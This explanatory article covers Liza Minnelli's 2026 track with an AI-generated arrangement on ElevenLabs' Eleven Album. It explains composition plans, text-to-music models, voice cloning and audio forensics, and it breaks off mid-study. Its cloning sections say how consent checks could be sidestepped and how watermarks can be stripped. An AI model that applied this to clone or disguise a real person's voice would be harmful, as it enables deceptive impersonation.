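# Liza Minnelli's "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" and its AI-generated arrangement

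## The song, the singer and the album

"Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" is a dance track by the American singer and actress Liza Minnelli, released on 21 January 2026, when she was 79. It appears on The Eleven Album, a compilation that the audio company ElevenLabs (2026) released to show artists working with Eleven Music, its model for generating music from written instructions. Minnelli speaks on the track, and AI supplied the instrumental arrangement, including its beat, harmony, sounds and structure. Minnelli insists that the voice is her own and not a voice clone, a model that generates new speech or singing in a particular person's voice, but news reports disagreed about whether it was.

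The sources also spell the title differently. Minnelli's Facebook post announcing the song, which Coleman (2026) quoted in *Liza Minnelli defends AI use on first new song in 13 years* for Entertainment Weekly, has "Till" and no comma. Her press release of 23 January, EIN Presswire's *The release aligns with her memoir of the same title* (2026), has both "Till" and "Til". Her memoir has the same title with an exclamation mark. Below, "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" is the song and *Kids, Wait Till You Hear This!* is the book.

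### What a listener hears

The Independent's *Liza Minnelli clarifies how much AI was used in her new song* describes the sound most clearly, as a dance and deep-house arrangement over which Minnelli speaks lines and shout-outs but does not sing. Deep house is a mellow kind of house music, usually around 120 beats a minute, with a bass drum on every beat and warm chords influenced by jazz and soul.

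The song has few words. Minnelli repeats the title and the phrase "All eyes on you", which becomes "All eyes on me" at the end, according to eWeek's *Liza Minnelli, Art Garfunkel Join Artists Co-Creating Songs With ElevenLabs AI Tech* (2026). eWeek took this from another outlet's report, but the other accounts are consistent with it. The Daily Beast's *Music Legend, 79, Ends 13-Year Hiatus With AI Song* reports that Minnelli contributed "vocal ad-libs", and The Star's *Liza Minnelli defends use of AI on first new song in 13 years* (2026) describes her speaking various phrases over a techno beat. Techno is a separate genre from deep house, harder and more mechanical. Minnelli and eWeek both used the umbrella term EDM, for electronic dance music. Journalists apply these labels loosely, and the differences probably reflect how each writer heard the track rather than different versions of it.

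The reviewer in Mashable's *An AI Liza Minnelli is the star of the 'Eleven Album'* (2026) had expected a Broadway show tune. The reviewer's nearest comparison was "Barbra Streisand", a 2010 dance hit by the duo Duck Sauce. The comparison was meant unkindly, but it helps explain how the track works. Duck Sauce's record has almost no words apart from Streisand's name, which a voice speaks at intervals over a beat and a looped melody.

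Minnelli's voice gives "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" its personality, but as on other records of that type, the arrangement supplies nearly all of the music. Without her handful of spoken phrases, the song would still be a complete, if anonymous, dance track. Minnelli says that AI made only the arrangement, but the arrangement is most of what the listener hears.

The two halves are also easy to join because the vocal is spoken. Producers usually build a recording from stems, which are layers such as drums, bass or voice that they can mix separately. A sung stem has to match the key and chords of the backing, but a spoken one only has to be timed correctly, so a producer can change the backing without re-recording the performer.

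### Minnelli's earlier recordings

Minnelli is the daughter of the singer and actress Judy Garland and the film director Vincente Minnelli. She won an Oscar for *Cabaret* (1972) and also has an Emmy, a Grammy and a Tony. Most of her records are of theatre songs and American standards, so a club track surprised some listeners.

In 1989 Minnelli made the album *Results* with the Pet Shop Boys, the English synth-pop duo of Neil Tennant and Chris Lowe, who wrote most of the songs and co-produced the record. Its best-known single, a dance version of Stephen Sondheim's "Losing My Mind", reached the top ten in Britain. In a 2026 Instagram announcement, Minnelli called the new song "my first EDM single since The Pet Shop Boys era". TV Insider's *Liza Minnelli Divides Fans With AI in Her First Song* quotes the announcement. In its opening line Minnelli describes herself as "losing my mind", which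 looks like a nod to the old single.

Synthesizers and drum machines also dominate Minnelli's earlier album *Results*, so electronic backing is not new for her. Musicians wrote and programmed the parts on that album and she sang over them, whereas a model generated the backing for the 2026 song and she talked instead of singing.

Several headlines made a broader claim, that this was Minnelli's first new song in 13 years. It holds, though narrowly, and it depends on what one counts:

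- *Confessions*, Minnelli's most recent studio album, came out in September 2010. Even then the performances were not new. Minnelli had sung the standards on it nearly a decade earlier at the home of the producer Bruce Roberts, with Billy Stritch at the keyboard, and Roberts came across the tapes in 2009.
- "A Love Letter from the Times" dates from 2013. Minnelli recorded it for the NBC musical drama *Smash* and performed it in the second-season episode "The Surprise Party". This is the song from which the 13 years run. The Daily Beast credits Minnelli with writing it, but both The Independent and Coleman say that she recorded it.
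- *Act One*, a 2021 album by the singer Nicolas King, has an introduction that Minnelli recorded. Coleman mentions it directly after repeating the 13-year figure.

If a new song means one that Minnelli performs as the lead artist, the *Smash* number is the last before 2026 and the headlines are right. Counting any new recording of her voice on a music release shortens the gap to about five years. Counting only records under her own name lengthens it to more than fifteen, because the *Smash* number was made for a television series. In any case, there are few recent recordings of Minnelli to compare with the voice on the 2026 track.

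### ElevenLabs and the 13 contributors

ElevenLabs, founded in 2022, became known for synthetic speech, which its customers use for voice-overs and interactive voice agents in more than 30 languages. It also runs the Iconic Marketplace, where companies ask rights holders for permission to use AI versions of famous voices. Its music business is newer, and The Eleven Album was largely a demonstration of it.

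ElevenLabs named 13 contributors at the launch. The table draws on descriptions from its press release, from *Introducing The Eleven Album* and from the album's page, *Meet the Eleven Album*. Track details come from Mashable, The Independent, eWeek and the artists' own statements.

| Contributor | Who they are | Their track |
|---|---|---|
| Liza Minnelli | Singer and actress | "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" |
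| Art Garfunkel | Singer, formerly of Simon & Garfunkel | "Authorship", spoken word over piano and falling rain |
| Michael Feinstein | Singer and pianist, specialist in the Great American Songbook | Possibly a dance track made with Bobby Day (see below) |
| Patrick Patrikios | Songwriter and producer for Britney Spears and others | No title in these accounts |
| King Willonius | Comedian and musician who works with AI | No title in these accounts |
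| IAMSU! | Rapper and producer from the San Francisco Bay Area | No title in these accounts |
| Demitri Lerios | Film and television composer | An instrumental in the manner of a film score |
| Emily Falvey | Nashville singer and songwriter | A song written over a generated tropical house track |
| Sunsetto | Singer, songwriter and producer from Halifax, Nova Scotia | No title in these accounts |
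| KondZilla | Brazilian music brand with a very large YouTube channel | "She got that fire", trap and R&B in English |
| Chris Lyons | Producer and DJ, and a partner at the venture capital firm a16z | No title in these accounts |
| Kai | "Virtual anime DJ" | "Uno, Dos, Tres" |
| Angelbaby | Virtual artist in a grunge and post-punk style | No title in these accounts |

The 13 contributors are an odder group than the publicity about "GRAMMY-winning legends" suggests. Two of them, Kai and Angelbaby, are virtual characters. Chris Lyons's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, is an investor in ElevenLabs. KondZilla is both a stage name and a company, and on the album's page ElevenLabs describes the contributor as a partner director at that company. ElevenLabs spells the film composer's name "Leiros" in the press release and "Lerios" on the album's page.

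ElevenLabs gives different streaming totals for the album's contributors. In its press release, the company credits them with more than 5 billion streams combined, but further down its chief executive, Mati Staniszewski, puts the total at more than 1 billion. On the album's page, ElevenLabs attributes over 5 billion to the producer Patrikios alone, so the larger figure may mostly reflect one producer's back catalogue.

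The contributors also used the model in different ways. Falvey generated a backing track and wrote a song over it. KondZilla tried to bring elements of Brazilian funk into an English-language track. Consequence's *Liza Minnelli and Art Garfunkel Lend Their Voices to New AI Album* relays a Billboard report that some songs on the album are entirely AI-generated, sometimes with AI imitations of the voices of famous people who had agreed to take part, and that on others people added their own ideas and voices to AI backing tracks. We can therefore learn little about any one song, including Minnelli's, from a general statement about how ElevenLabs and its artists made the album.

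### Release and track count

ElevenLabs put the album on its own website and on Spotify on 21 January. Consequence described the arrangement with Spotify as exclusive, but that is hard to reconcile with ElevenLabs streaming songs on its own site the same day. Minnelli's press release two days later also listed the song as available on all major streaming platforms and for sale from digital music shops. Art Garfunkel's *The Eleven Album* (2026), a post on his official website, likewise listed the album as available on the major platforms.

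Part of the confusion may come from the word "album". ElevenLabs said the artists released their tracks through their own streaming channels, and Mashable found many of the songs in a public Spotify playlist. The Eleven Album seems to have been a label for a set of separate releases more than a record with a fixed running order. ElevenLabs also called it a "music series" in its press release.

That would help explain why journalists disagreed about the album's length. McQuarrie (2026) gave the number of tracks as eight in *Renowned Artists Collaborated on The Eleven Album by ElevenLabs*, while The Daily Beast counted 11 and The Star 13. According to Mashable, the Spotify playlist was incomplete at launch, and Minnelli's song was among those available only on the company's website. An ElevenLabs spokesperson promised that the rest would reach Spotify soon. A writer who counted the tracks on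 the playlist in the first days would therefore have found fewer than one who counted the names in the press release. The figure of 11 could come from a fuller playlist or from the album's name. None of the three writers explains the count, so these are guesses, but only 13 matches the list of contributors.

The available sources do not provide a definitive track list. ElevenLabs named the artists in its press release, its announcement and the album's page, but gave no song titles there. Press reports give only four titles, those of the songs by Minnelli, Garfunkel, KondZilla and Kai. The album has also grown since its launch with 13 artists. By June 2026, ElevenLabs listed 20 on the album's page, having added seven: Lei Swan, Stefano, Poison Ivory, Danger Twins, Kes, Justin Love and Skye Louise.

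### The memoir and Michael Feinstein

Minnelli called the song "a tease for my book" in the Facebook post, and the book followed seven weeks later, on 10 March 2026. When she announced the memoir in 2024, she complained that earlier screen accounts of her life had been wrong, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Liza Minnelli to release memoir claiming documentaries 'didn't get it right'*. The book covers her childhood around the MGM film studio, her mother's addictions and her own, *Cabaret*, and her marriages and divorces.

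The song's reported words repeat the book's title and turn attention from "you" to "me", but they tell none of the book's story. They give little support to the press release's description of the song as a "musical extension" of the memoir that deepens its themes of authorship, resilience, humour and self-determination. "Tease" is more accurate. Garfunkel's contribution is more closely tied to a book, since his spoken text on "Authorship" is an excerpt from his memoir, *What Is It All But Luminous*. He and Minnelli, the two most famous singers on an album meant to promote a music generator, both contributed speech connected to their memoirs.

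The memoir is credited to Minnelli "as told to Michael Feinstein", whom Publishers Weekly's *Kids, Wait till You Hear This!* (2026) describes as a longtime friend. Minnelli talked through her life with Feinstein and worked on the text with two journalists, Josh Getlin and Heidi Evans. Feinstein is also one of the 13 contributors to The Eleven Album. He and Minnelli share a media representative, who is named at the end of the song's press release.

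Feinstein may also have worked on the song. In a statement for ElevenLabs' press release, he said that "our track, created with my music partner Bobby Day" sounded like a traditional dance track, but he did not name it. "Our" could mean Feinstein and Day, who would then have made a separate dance number whose title no report gives. That reading fits ElevenLabs' statement that each contributor produced an original track. "Our" could also mean Feinstein and Minnelli. Her song is the dance track that the press covered, he was already her collaborator on the book it advertises, and she wrote on Facebook that critics should have consulted her "partners", whom she did not name. If he meant Minnelli, he and Day probably directed the making of the arrangement, and the 13 contributors named at launch made at most 12 tracks. These statements do not settle the question, and Minnelli's press release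 mentions the musicians and arrangers who advised on the recording without naming them.

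## How Eleven Music generates an arrangement

Minnelli's arrangement was made with Eleven Music. A user writes a prompt or a more detailed plan, the model generates the music, and the user revises individual sections and exports the result. ElevenLabs has documented these steps, but it has published far less about how the model works and has not described the session that produced the arrangement.

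### The launch date and the version in use

ElevenLabs launched Eleven Music on 5 August 2025 and announced it that day in *Press Release from Business Wire* (2025). Music Business Worldwide covered the launch in *Eleven Music, new AI rival to Suno, launches with Kobalt, Merlin deals*. By 20 August, according to ElevenLabs' *Changelog* (2025), every paying customer could also use the model through the API, which lets other software send it requests.

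Mashable nevertheless dated the launch to December 2025, without explaining why. ElevenLabs may have contributed to the confusion by calling the model "newly unveiled" in its January press release, when it was more than five months old. The names are also easy to confuse. Eleven Music is the model, while ElevenMusic, written as one word, is a later streaming and remixing service. Its app appeared on 1 April 2026 and the full platform at the end of that month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *ElevenLabs officially launches ElevenMusic as AI music creation and streaming platform*.

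The public model in January 2026 was the original one, now called Music v1. Music v2 followed on 26 May 2026, according to the newsletter AI Musicpreneur. ElevenLabs announced the next update in September in *Introducing Music v2.5, our best music model yet* (Mulliner, 2026).

| Date | Release | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Eleven Music (v1) | Songs or instrumentals from prompts, with editing by section |
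| 20 August 2025 | API for all paid users | Music and section plans on request from other software |
| 21 January 2026 | The Eleven Album | No new model version that ElevenLabs has documented |
| April 2026 | ElevenMusic app and platform | Streaming, remixing and generation in one service |
| 26 May 2026 | Music v2 | Longer structures, changes of genre within a track, better regeneration of single parts |
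| 25 August 2026 | Composer | Several takes of one section, side by side |
| 11 September 2026 | Music v2.5 | More layered sound and, in ElevenMusic, lossless downloads |

Minnelli's track probably came from v1, but in August 2025 ElevenLabs had promised another model, Eleven Music Pro, "in the coming months", and contributors to a showcase album might have had early access to an unreleased model. ElevenLabs mentioned only Eleven Music when it announced the album.

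### From prompt to plan

A prompt describes the music in ordinary language. In its product guide, *Music*, ElevenLabs advises users to give the genre, instruments, mood, tempo and intended use. One sample prompt in the company's launch post, *Eleven Music is Here*, describes dark film-trailer music with horns and rising tension, and ends with the words "completely instrumental". Eleven Music can also generate vocals, so anyone who wants only an arrangement needs an instruction like this. PlexusOne, which documents third-party software for the API, lists a setting that forces an instrumental result.

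For more control, a user can replace the prompt with a composition plan, a structured list of the song's sections. The software can also draft a plan from a prompt, and the user can correct that plan before generating any audio. Drafting is free, and the prompt can be up to 4,100 characters long, according to ElevenLabs' *Create composition plan*.

The older version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans* describes the format for v1. Global styles apply to the whole song and can include a genre, an instrument, a key or a tempo such as "120 BPM" (beats per minute). Each section has a name, a duration, its own local styles and any lyrics. The user can list both styles to include and styles to avoid. A plan can have up to 30 sections of 3 to 120 seconds each and last up to ten minutes in total. The product guide gives a maximum of five minutes, perhaps because the website and the API have different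 limits.

Two of ElevenLabs' sample plans are close to what a track like Minnelli's would need. The plan for film music leaves the lyrics of every section empty and lists "vocals" and "lyrics" among the styles to avoid. The plan for an advertisement specifies a five-second instrumental opening, ten seconds of "spoken voiceover" by a "confident male voice" over background music, and a five-second ending. Eleven Music can therefore generate a talking voice along with the music under it, although the voice is generic rather than cloned.

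The Daily Beast quoted Minnelli as saying that ElevenLabs "used AI arrangements. Not AI vocals." If so, the work resembled the film-music plan in that it combined a generated instrumental with a recording of her speaking.

ElevenLabs has since changed the format. According to the current version of ElevenLabs' *Composition plans*, a plan for v2 or v2.5 is an ordered list of chunks, each with its own text, duration and styles. There are no global styles, but the first chunk sets the tone and genre of the whole song, and the user chooses how closely each chunk follows the ones around it. A chunk can also point to audio from a stored song, either to keep that passage unchanged or to guide new music. The API still accepts v1 plans, according to ElevenLabs' notice to developers, *Introducing Music v2*.

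### Generating, editing and exporting

When generating audio from a v1 plan, the model keeps strictly to the planned durations unless the user turns that setting off. ElevenLabs says looser timing gives better sound and more natural transitions. On the website, the user can request several variants from the same prompt and pick one.

Users edit a song by changing its instructions. They can add or delete a section, change its length, rewrite its lyrics, or attach styles such as "hi-hats fade out". They can also type a request such as "Make the chorus more energetic". The audio stays the same until they press Generate, and the model then produces a new version of the song with all the changes.

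Section editing was available from the launch, but ElevenLabs has improved it since January 2026. In its general announcement, also titled *Introducing Music v2*, the company promises that "improved inpainting" lets a user regenerate a song's bridge and leave everything else exactly as it was. Inpainting means regenerating one part of a recording to fit what surrounds it, and the word "improved" implies that v1 could already do this, but less well. ElevenLabs' *Composer* introduced a tool for comparing several takes of a verse or chorus before choosing one. Someone revising Minnelli's arrangement in late 2025 or early 2026 probably had a clumsier process and was more likely to disturb one passage while repairing another.

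The export format matters to anyone who wants to mix the music with a voice. The product guide specifies MP3 files at 128 to 192 kilobits a second, compared with 1,411 for uncompressed CD audio. MP3 files are smaller because they discard detail that most listeners will not miss. They are adequate for listening, but further processing can make the losses audible. Mulliner offers lossless downloads in ElevenMusic only from September 2026, with limits of five a day on the free plan and 400 a month on the Pro plan.

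For the album, ElevenLabs advertised "up to six studio-quality stems" but did not say which six, or whether the model generates them separately. PlexusOne describes the API's stem function as separating a song into vocals, drums, bass and other parts. That would make it source separation, in which software splits a finished recording into approximate stems. Separated stems usually contain traces of one another, such as a faint cymbal in the bass. These traces are hardly noticeable when the stems stay near their original balance, but a producer who mutes the drums may still hear them faintly in the other stems.

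### How text-to-music models work in general

Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros released Riffusion in December 2022. They took Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text, and trained it further on spectrograms, which are images of sound with time along one axis and pitch along the other. Given a prompt such as "bossa nova with electric guitar", Riffusion generated a new spectrogram, which software converted into audio.

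Many later systems replace the picture with a compressed representation that a neural network has learned. Compression is necessary because one second of CD-quality stereo consists of 88,200 numbers, so a three-minute song has almost 16 million. An encoder reduces them to a much shorter sequence, and a matching decoder turns that sequence back into sound. *Long-form music generation with latent diffusion* (Evans et al., 2024) uses about 21.5 steps a second with 64 numbers in each. That is roughly 1,400 numbers a second, a reduction by a factor of 64.

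The generating model works only on these compressed sequences. Another network converts the prompt into numbers that condition the model's output, so a request for deep house produces different music from a request for a string quartet.

One way to train such a model is flow matching, which Gong and colleagues used in *ACE-Step* (2025), a paper on an openly available music generator. Call the compressed version of a real recording x₁, a sequence of random noise of the same size x₀, and the text condition c. During training, the computer picks a number t between 0 and 1 and blends the noise with the music:

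xₜ = (1 − t) · x₀ + t · x₁

At t = 0 the blend is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recording. The direction from noise to music is x₁ − x₀. The model, v, receives the blend, the value of t and the text, and has to predict that direction. Training reduces the average squared error:

loss = average of ‖ v(xₜ, t, c) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Suppose a single number in the sequence is 0.8 in the noise and −0.2 in the music. The blend halfway between them is 0.3, and the correct direction is −1.0. Following that direction for the remaining half gives 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, the value in the music. Training repeats this exercise across a large collection of music paired with matching descriptions.

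To generate something new, the computer starts from fresh noise, with no recording as a target. It uses the model to compute a direction, moves a small step that way, and repeats until t reaches 1. The decoder then converts the finished sequence into sound. Different starting noise leads to a different piece, so one prompt can yield any number of variants.

Other systems work differently. *Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet et al., 2023) introduced MusicGen, which represents music as a compressed series of discrete codes and predicts them in order, much as a language model predicts the next word.

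ElevenLabs has not said which approach it uses. Its launch announcements and user documentation cover the inputs, limits, editing tools and file formats, but not the model's architecture, size, training method or audio compression method. The features offer only weak clues. Inpainting suits models that refine a whole passage at once, as in flow matching, while the API's streaming function would suit a model that generates music in order, but engineers can build either feature with either kind of model. The account above therefore explains the field in general and may not describe Eleven Music in detail.

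### An illustration: placing speech over a generated track

The following example shows how someone could fit spoken phrases to a generated arrangement. Its tempo, structure and timings are invented, not measured from "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This" or reconstructed from its session.

Dance producers usually build in blocks of 8 or 16 bars, but section lengths in ElevenLabs' plans are in milliseconds, so the user has to convert bars to time. At 124 beats a minute, which is typical of house music, one beat lasts 60 ÷ 124 = 0.484 seconds, a four-beat bar 1.94 seconds, and 16 bars 31 seconds. ElevenLabs did not do this conversion in its sample advertisement, where the five-second opening at 120 beats a minute lasts two and a half bars and the voiceover section begins in the middle of a bar.

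A plan of 64 bars, a little over two minutes, could look like this, with the phrases that eWeek reported from the song:

| Section | Bars | Starts at | Duration in the plan | Spoken phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 1–16 | 0.0 s | 30,968 ms | Title, in bar 16 (29.0 s) |
| First groove | 17–32 | 31.0 s | 30,968 ms | Title, in bar 24 (44.5 s) |
| Break without drums | 33–40 | 61.9 s | 15,484 ms | "All eyes on you", in bars 33 and 37 (61.9 s and 69.7 s) |
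| Second groove | 41–56 | 77.4 s | 30,968 ms | Title, in bar 48 (91.0 s) |
| Ending | 57–64 | 108.4 s | 15,484 ms | "All eyes on me", in bar 61 (116.1 s) |

The title has six syllables and takes about a second and a half to say, so it fits in one bar. If it starts with bar 16, it ends just under half a second before the full beat enters at bar 17, and the beat seems like a response to it. The break leaves more space around the voice, which suits a phrase the listener has not heard yet.

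The user would list "vocals" among the styles to avoid, generate the instrumental and export its stems. A producer would then load them into editing software, add the voice recording as another stem, and slide each phrase to its starting time. To mix the stems, the software multiplies each one's signal by its volume setting and adds the results. Chords occupy much of the same frequency range as speech, so the producer might lower the chord stem by 4 decibels during each phrase, to about 63% of its normal amplitude, and leave the drums and bass alone. An echo delayed by one beat, 0.484 seconds, would help the voice fit the rhythm.

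The generated music may not follow the plan exactly. Tempo is only one item in the list of styles, so the producer should measure it in the finished audio. If the model produced 123 beats a minute instead of 124, the 64th bar would end about a second late, and phrases placed by the table would drift steadily ahead of the beat. The producer could correct this by moving the phrases or stretching the audio slightly. Loosening the section durations for better sound creates the same problem.

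The people making the record could later replace the second groove with a new version of the same length and tempo without changing the vocal. They could also record the speaker before generating the music.

### What remains undisclosed about this track

AI generated the arrangement, according to both Minnelli and BroadwayWorld's *Liza Minnelli Partners with ElevenLabs on New AI Music Project*, but neither she nor ElevenLabs has given the production details in their public statements about the song:

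- **The prompt or plan.** A single line asking for a house track and a detailed plan with dozens of styles could both have led to this recording, but they would represent very different amounts of human direction.
- **Who wrote it.** It could have been Minnelli, Feinstein, Day, an employee of ElevenLabs or someone else. Mashable found it unclear how much Minnelli had to do with the production.
- **The number of versions.** Feinstein said in the album's press release that AI "may offer infinite options" and that creators "have to make the final choices". This suggests that he and Day chose among several results for their track, which may or may not be Minnelli's, but he gave no number.
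- **Human changes to the music.** It is unknown whether any of the musicians and arrangers who advised on the recording replaced a generated part or played a new one.
- **Who edited and mixed the recording.** Someone had to select the phrases, place them and balance them against the music, and those decisions shape a track with so few words.
- **The order of work.** Minnelli may have spoken to a finished arrangement, or someone may have fitted the music around phrases that she had already recorded.

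ElevenLabs said more about the sequel, Eleven Album Vol. 2, an eight-track release from April 2026. It features the seven artists whom the company later added to the album's page. According to Music Business Worldwide, the executive producer was Roahn Hylton, who said that real singers performed the vocals.

A listener can measure the tempo, key and section lengths of Minnelli's song but cannot work out the prompt from them, because different prompts can produce similar tracks. The same prompt can also produce many different tracks. The missing details can come only from the people who made the record or from the files they kept.

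## How the voice could have been made, and how to tell

Minnelli speaks only a few short phrases on "Kids, Wait Til You Hear This", and they could plausibly have been made in three ways. She could have recorded them for the song, a producer could have cut them from older recordings of her, or someone could have typed them into a voice clone. If Minnelli is right that AI supplied only the music, nobody used a clone, but the recording could still be new or old. Nobody seems to have published a forensic test of the track.

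### New and old recordings

For a new recording, Minnelli would speak into a microphone in a quiet room. An engineer would usually record several takes of each phrase, choose the best, trim them, even out the volume and add effects such as echo. Most evidence of the session would be outside the finished song, in the rejected takes, the talk between them and the dates of the files. In the song itself, separate takes of the title would differ slightly in timing and pitch, because nobody says a line exactly the same way twice. That clue is lost if the producer copies one take throughout the track.

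Minnelli has been famous since the 1960s, so a producer looking for old phrases would have many recordings to search. "All eyes on you" is common enough to appear in an interview or between songs at a concert. The title phrase is less common, but any tapes of her conversations with Michael Feinstein for the memoir might contain it. The producer could also join words from different sentences, though the intonation often sounds wrong at the join. If a band or an audience was audible behind the voice, source separation could remove most of it.

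Phrases taken from old recordings may leave traces such as room echo or background hiss that changes from one phrase to the next, leftover applause, or a voice that sounds much younger than 79. The best evidence would be the original recording containing the same words.

The critic Amante wrote in *ElevenLabs and the clone album* that Minnelli's voice repeats without ever breaking into song, almost as if someone had composed it from clips of old interviews. That is an impression, and a newly recorded phrase copied several times by a producer could easily sound the same.

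Producers may also use AI software on a real recording, for instance to remove noise. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, treats noise reduction, equalization (changing the balance of high and low frequencies) and added reverberation as standard editing, and puts a fake voice that attributes new statements to someone in a different category. By that standard, a recording of Minnelli's voice would still be real after an AI tool had cleaned it.

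### How ElevenLabs clones a voice

A clone can say things that the speaker never said. According to ElevenLabs' *Voice cloning*, the system learns patterns of timbre, cadence, accent and pronunciation from recordings and uses them to guide new speech. The process has four steps:

1. The user uploads samples of the voice. If other people are talking on the recording, software can isolate the right speaker first, though this leaves slight distortions.
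2. The system prepares the clone, either by keeping the samples as a reference or by training a model on them.
3. The user types the words.
4. The model generates speech in that voice. The user can try again until the delivery is right.

ElevenLabs offers two kinds of clone, which differ mainly in whether the model itself changes. For an instant clone, the model stays the same and uses the sample each time it generates speech. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the speaker's recordings, which changes its internal parameters. The figures below come from ElevenLabs' user documentation.

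| | Instant clone | Professional clone |
|---|---|---|
| Audio recommended | 1–2 minutes | 30–180 minutes |
| Change to the model | None | Fine-tuning on the speaker's voice |
| Preparation time | Almost none | Usually 3–6 hours, sometimes up to 24 |
| Main weakness | Very unusual voices, and moods missing from the sample | Poor or inconsistent recordings |

Minnelli's voice is distinctive, and the track reportedly includes shout-outs as well as ordinary speech, so an instant clone made from a calm interview might have sounded wrong. A professional clone would have been the better choice, and her archive contains far more than 30 minutes of speech. But ElevenLabs advises users to keep the delivery consistent, so someone would have had to choose recordings from a similar period and in a similar mood. The company also says that a clone can copy pauses, deep breaths and "uhms", so a breath before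 a phrase is poor evidence that a person recorded it.

For a professional clone, the user also has to pass an identity check. According to an ElevenLabs guide, the software displays a text that the user must read aloud within about ten seconds. The software then compares that voice with the uploaded samples. Customers may make professional clones only of their own voices, even if another person consents to being cloned, according to ElevenLabs' documentation. Under those rules, Minnelli would have had to read the text herself.

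ElevenLabs acknowledges that its check can confirm that the user was present and taking part, but cannot guarantee that the uploaded recordings are of that person. The company now says that it verifies both instant and professional clones. However, NBC News' *Liza Minnelli is among the artists who collaborated* reported a January 2026 email in which the company's partnerships lead, Dustin Blank, described the check only for professional clones. The article also cites a 2025 Consumer Reports investigation, which found that several cloning companies, including ElevenLabs, required only that users tick a box to say that the speaker had agreed. It may therefore have been easy to make an instant clone without Minnelli's involvement while the song was in production.

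The self-service rules also do not cover everything ElevenLabs does. Under agreements with their estates, its reading app offers the voices of dead actors, including Minnelli's mother, Judy Garland, who never read a verification text. ElevenLabs could have cloned Minnelli's voice under a similar agreement, perhaps through the Iconic Marketplace, or someone could have used another company's software without any of these checks.

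### Session files and witnesses

The original session recordings would be better evidence than any analysis of the released song. Studios often save recordings as Broadcast Wave files, which store technical information such as time codes alongside the sound. Long, dated takes in which Minnelli tries the title several ways and chats to the engineer would be very hard to explain unless she had recorded the phrases for the song.

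File dates alone are weaker evidence, because anyone can change or strip ordinary metadata. Serra and colleagues describe C2PA, a standard for attaching a cryptographically signed history to a file. Changing the audio later breaks the signature. But the software has to attach that history when it makes or edits the file, so C2PA can't now authenticate a session that lacked it.

A clone would leave different records. ElevenLabs says it can trace all audio from its models to the user who generated it, so the company could search the speech generated in the months before the release for the song's phrases. A match would be strong evidence of a clone, but the lack of one would rule out only a clone made with ElevenLabs, and only if the company kept complete records and searched them properly.

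Neither Minnelli nor ElevenLabs has published such files. The public instead has Minnelli's own denial and a statement from her representative, reported by eWeek, that the voice is actually hers and not an AI re-creation. Minnelli and her representative are in a position to know, but they also have an obvious interest in the answer. An engineer or producer could settle more by saying when and where Minnelli spoke these words and who recorded them.

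### The "sonic fingerprint"

When the album came out, ElevenLabs seemed to offer a simple way to test whether its software had generated Minnelli's vocal. Sophia Noel, who works on the company's partnerships, told NBC News that each cloned voice includes a "sonic fingerprint", a unique sound frequency that shows ElevenLabs generated it. This would be a watermark, a signal hidden in generated audio so that software can later identify its origin. If every clone had one in January 2026, ElevenLabs could look for it in the vocal.

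ElevenLabs' later help page, *Is my audio being watermarked right now?*, contradicts this. It states flatly that no ElevenLabs audio from before June 2026 carries a watermark. In another version of the notice, ElevenLabs says only that no earlier audio carries a "SynthID watermark", the kind it introduced that summer. That wording leaves room for another kind of older mark, but ElevenLabs' documentation of its detection tools does not mention one. Noel may have been speaking loosely about the company's ability to trace or recognize its own audio. In any case, we can't tell whether the voice is a clone from the absence of a watermark in a January track.

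SynthID, from Google DeepMind, adds a quiet pattern at frequencies where the existing sound masks it, so software can detect it but people cannot hear it. Fletcher says in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* that the pattern survives trimming, speed changes, compression and conversion to another file type. ElevenLabs first added it to speech generated by free users and planned to cover all its products, including music, during July 2026.

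Watermarks in general can be fragile. Serra and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed them by passing the audio through a neural codec or a noise remover, or weakened them by playing the audio through a loudspeaker and recording it again. When software finds no watermark, someone may have removed it, or it may never have been there.

Even if ElevenLabs had watermarked everything from the start, a positive result for a track like Minnelli's would not show that the voice was generated. The arrangement came from Eleven Music, so its watermark could produce a positive result for the whole song even if the voice was real. To learn anything about the voice, someone would have to test the vocal stem before mixing.

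### ElevenLabs' own classifier

ElevenLabs' *Audio detector* describes the company's current tool, which first looks for a watermark. If it finds none, it uses the AI Speech Classifier, an older program that estimates from the characteristics of the sound whether ElevenLabs generated the audio. Only the classifier could help with a song from January 2026.

ElevenLabs reports that the classifier has 99% precision and 80% recall on unmodified files. That recall means it misses one in five generated files. That precision means 99% of the files it flags are generated, but the figure depends on how many real and generated files are in the test. If the test had equal numbers of each, the classifier would have wrongly flagged about 0.8% of the real recordings.

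The ElevenLabs classifier may be less accurate on Minnelli's song than on unmodified audio, because the song is a finished recording that mixes her voice with a full dance arrangement. When ElevenLabs launched the classifier in 2023, it reported accuracy above 99% for unmodified audio and above 90% for audio with reverberation or codec compression. It said that accuracy fell further with more processing and that adding other audio tracks also affected the result, but did not say by how much.

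The classifier also covers only some clones. ElevenLabs says it works only with the company's older speech models, and the tool's page, *AI Speech Classifier*, warns that it does not reliably recognize audio from the v3 model. It examines only the first minute of an upload and was never meant to recognize clones from other companies. Anyone can upload Minnelli's song to it, but a negative result would do little to rule out a cloned voice.

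### Independent detectors and mixed tracks

Many independent detectors look for faint marks that a generator's decoder leaves in the finished sound. Decoders commonly build the waveform with transposed convolution, which leaves small peaks at frequencies fixed by the decoder's design. People don't notice these peaks, but software can detect them. In *How Much AI Is in This Track?*, Garcia de la Cruz, López-Ayala and colleagues (2026) rebuilt one such detector from earlier work. It was right 99.97% of the time on songs that were either entirely real or entirely processed by this kind of decoder.

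That figure does not apply to Minnelli's song, because the arrangement is AI-generated and the detector has to determine whether the voice is too.

Rigaud, Meseguer-Brocal and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of AI-generated stems within hybrid human-AI music*, tested almost exactly this case. The researchers, who work for the streaming service Deezer, took 150 songs with separate vocal and accompaniment stems. To imitate AI generation, they passed some of these stems through EnCodec, a neural codec whose decoder leaves marks like those of music generators. They combined real and processed stems in all four ways and at five relative volumes, which gave 3,000 mixes.

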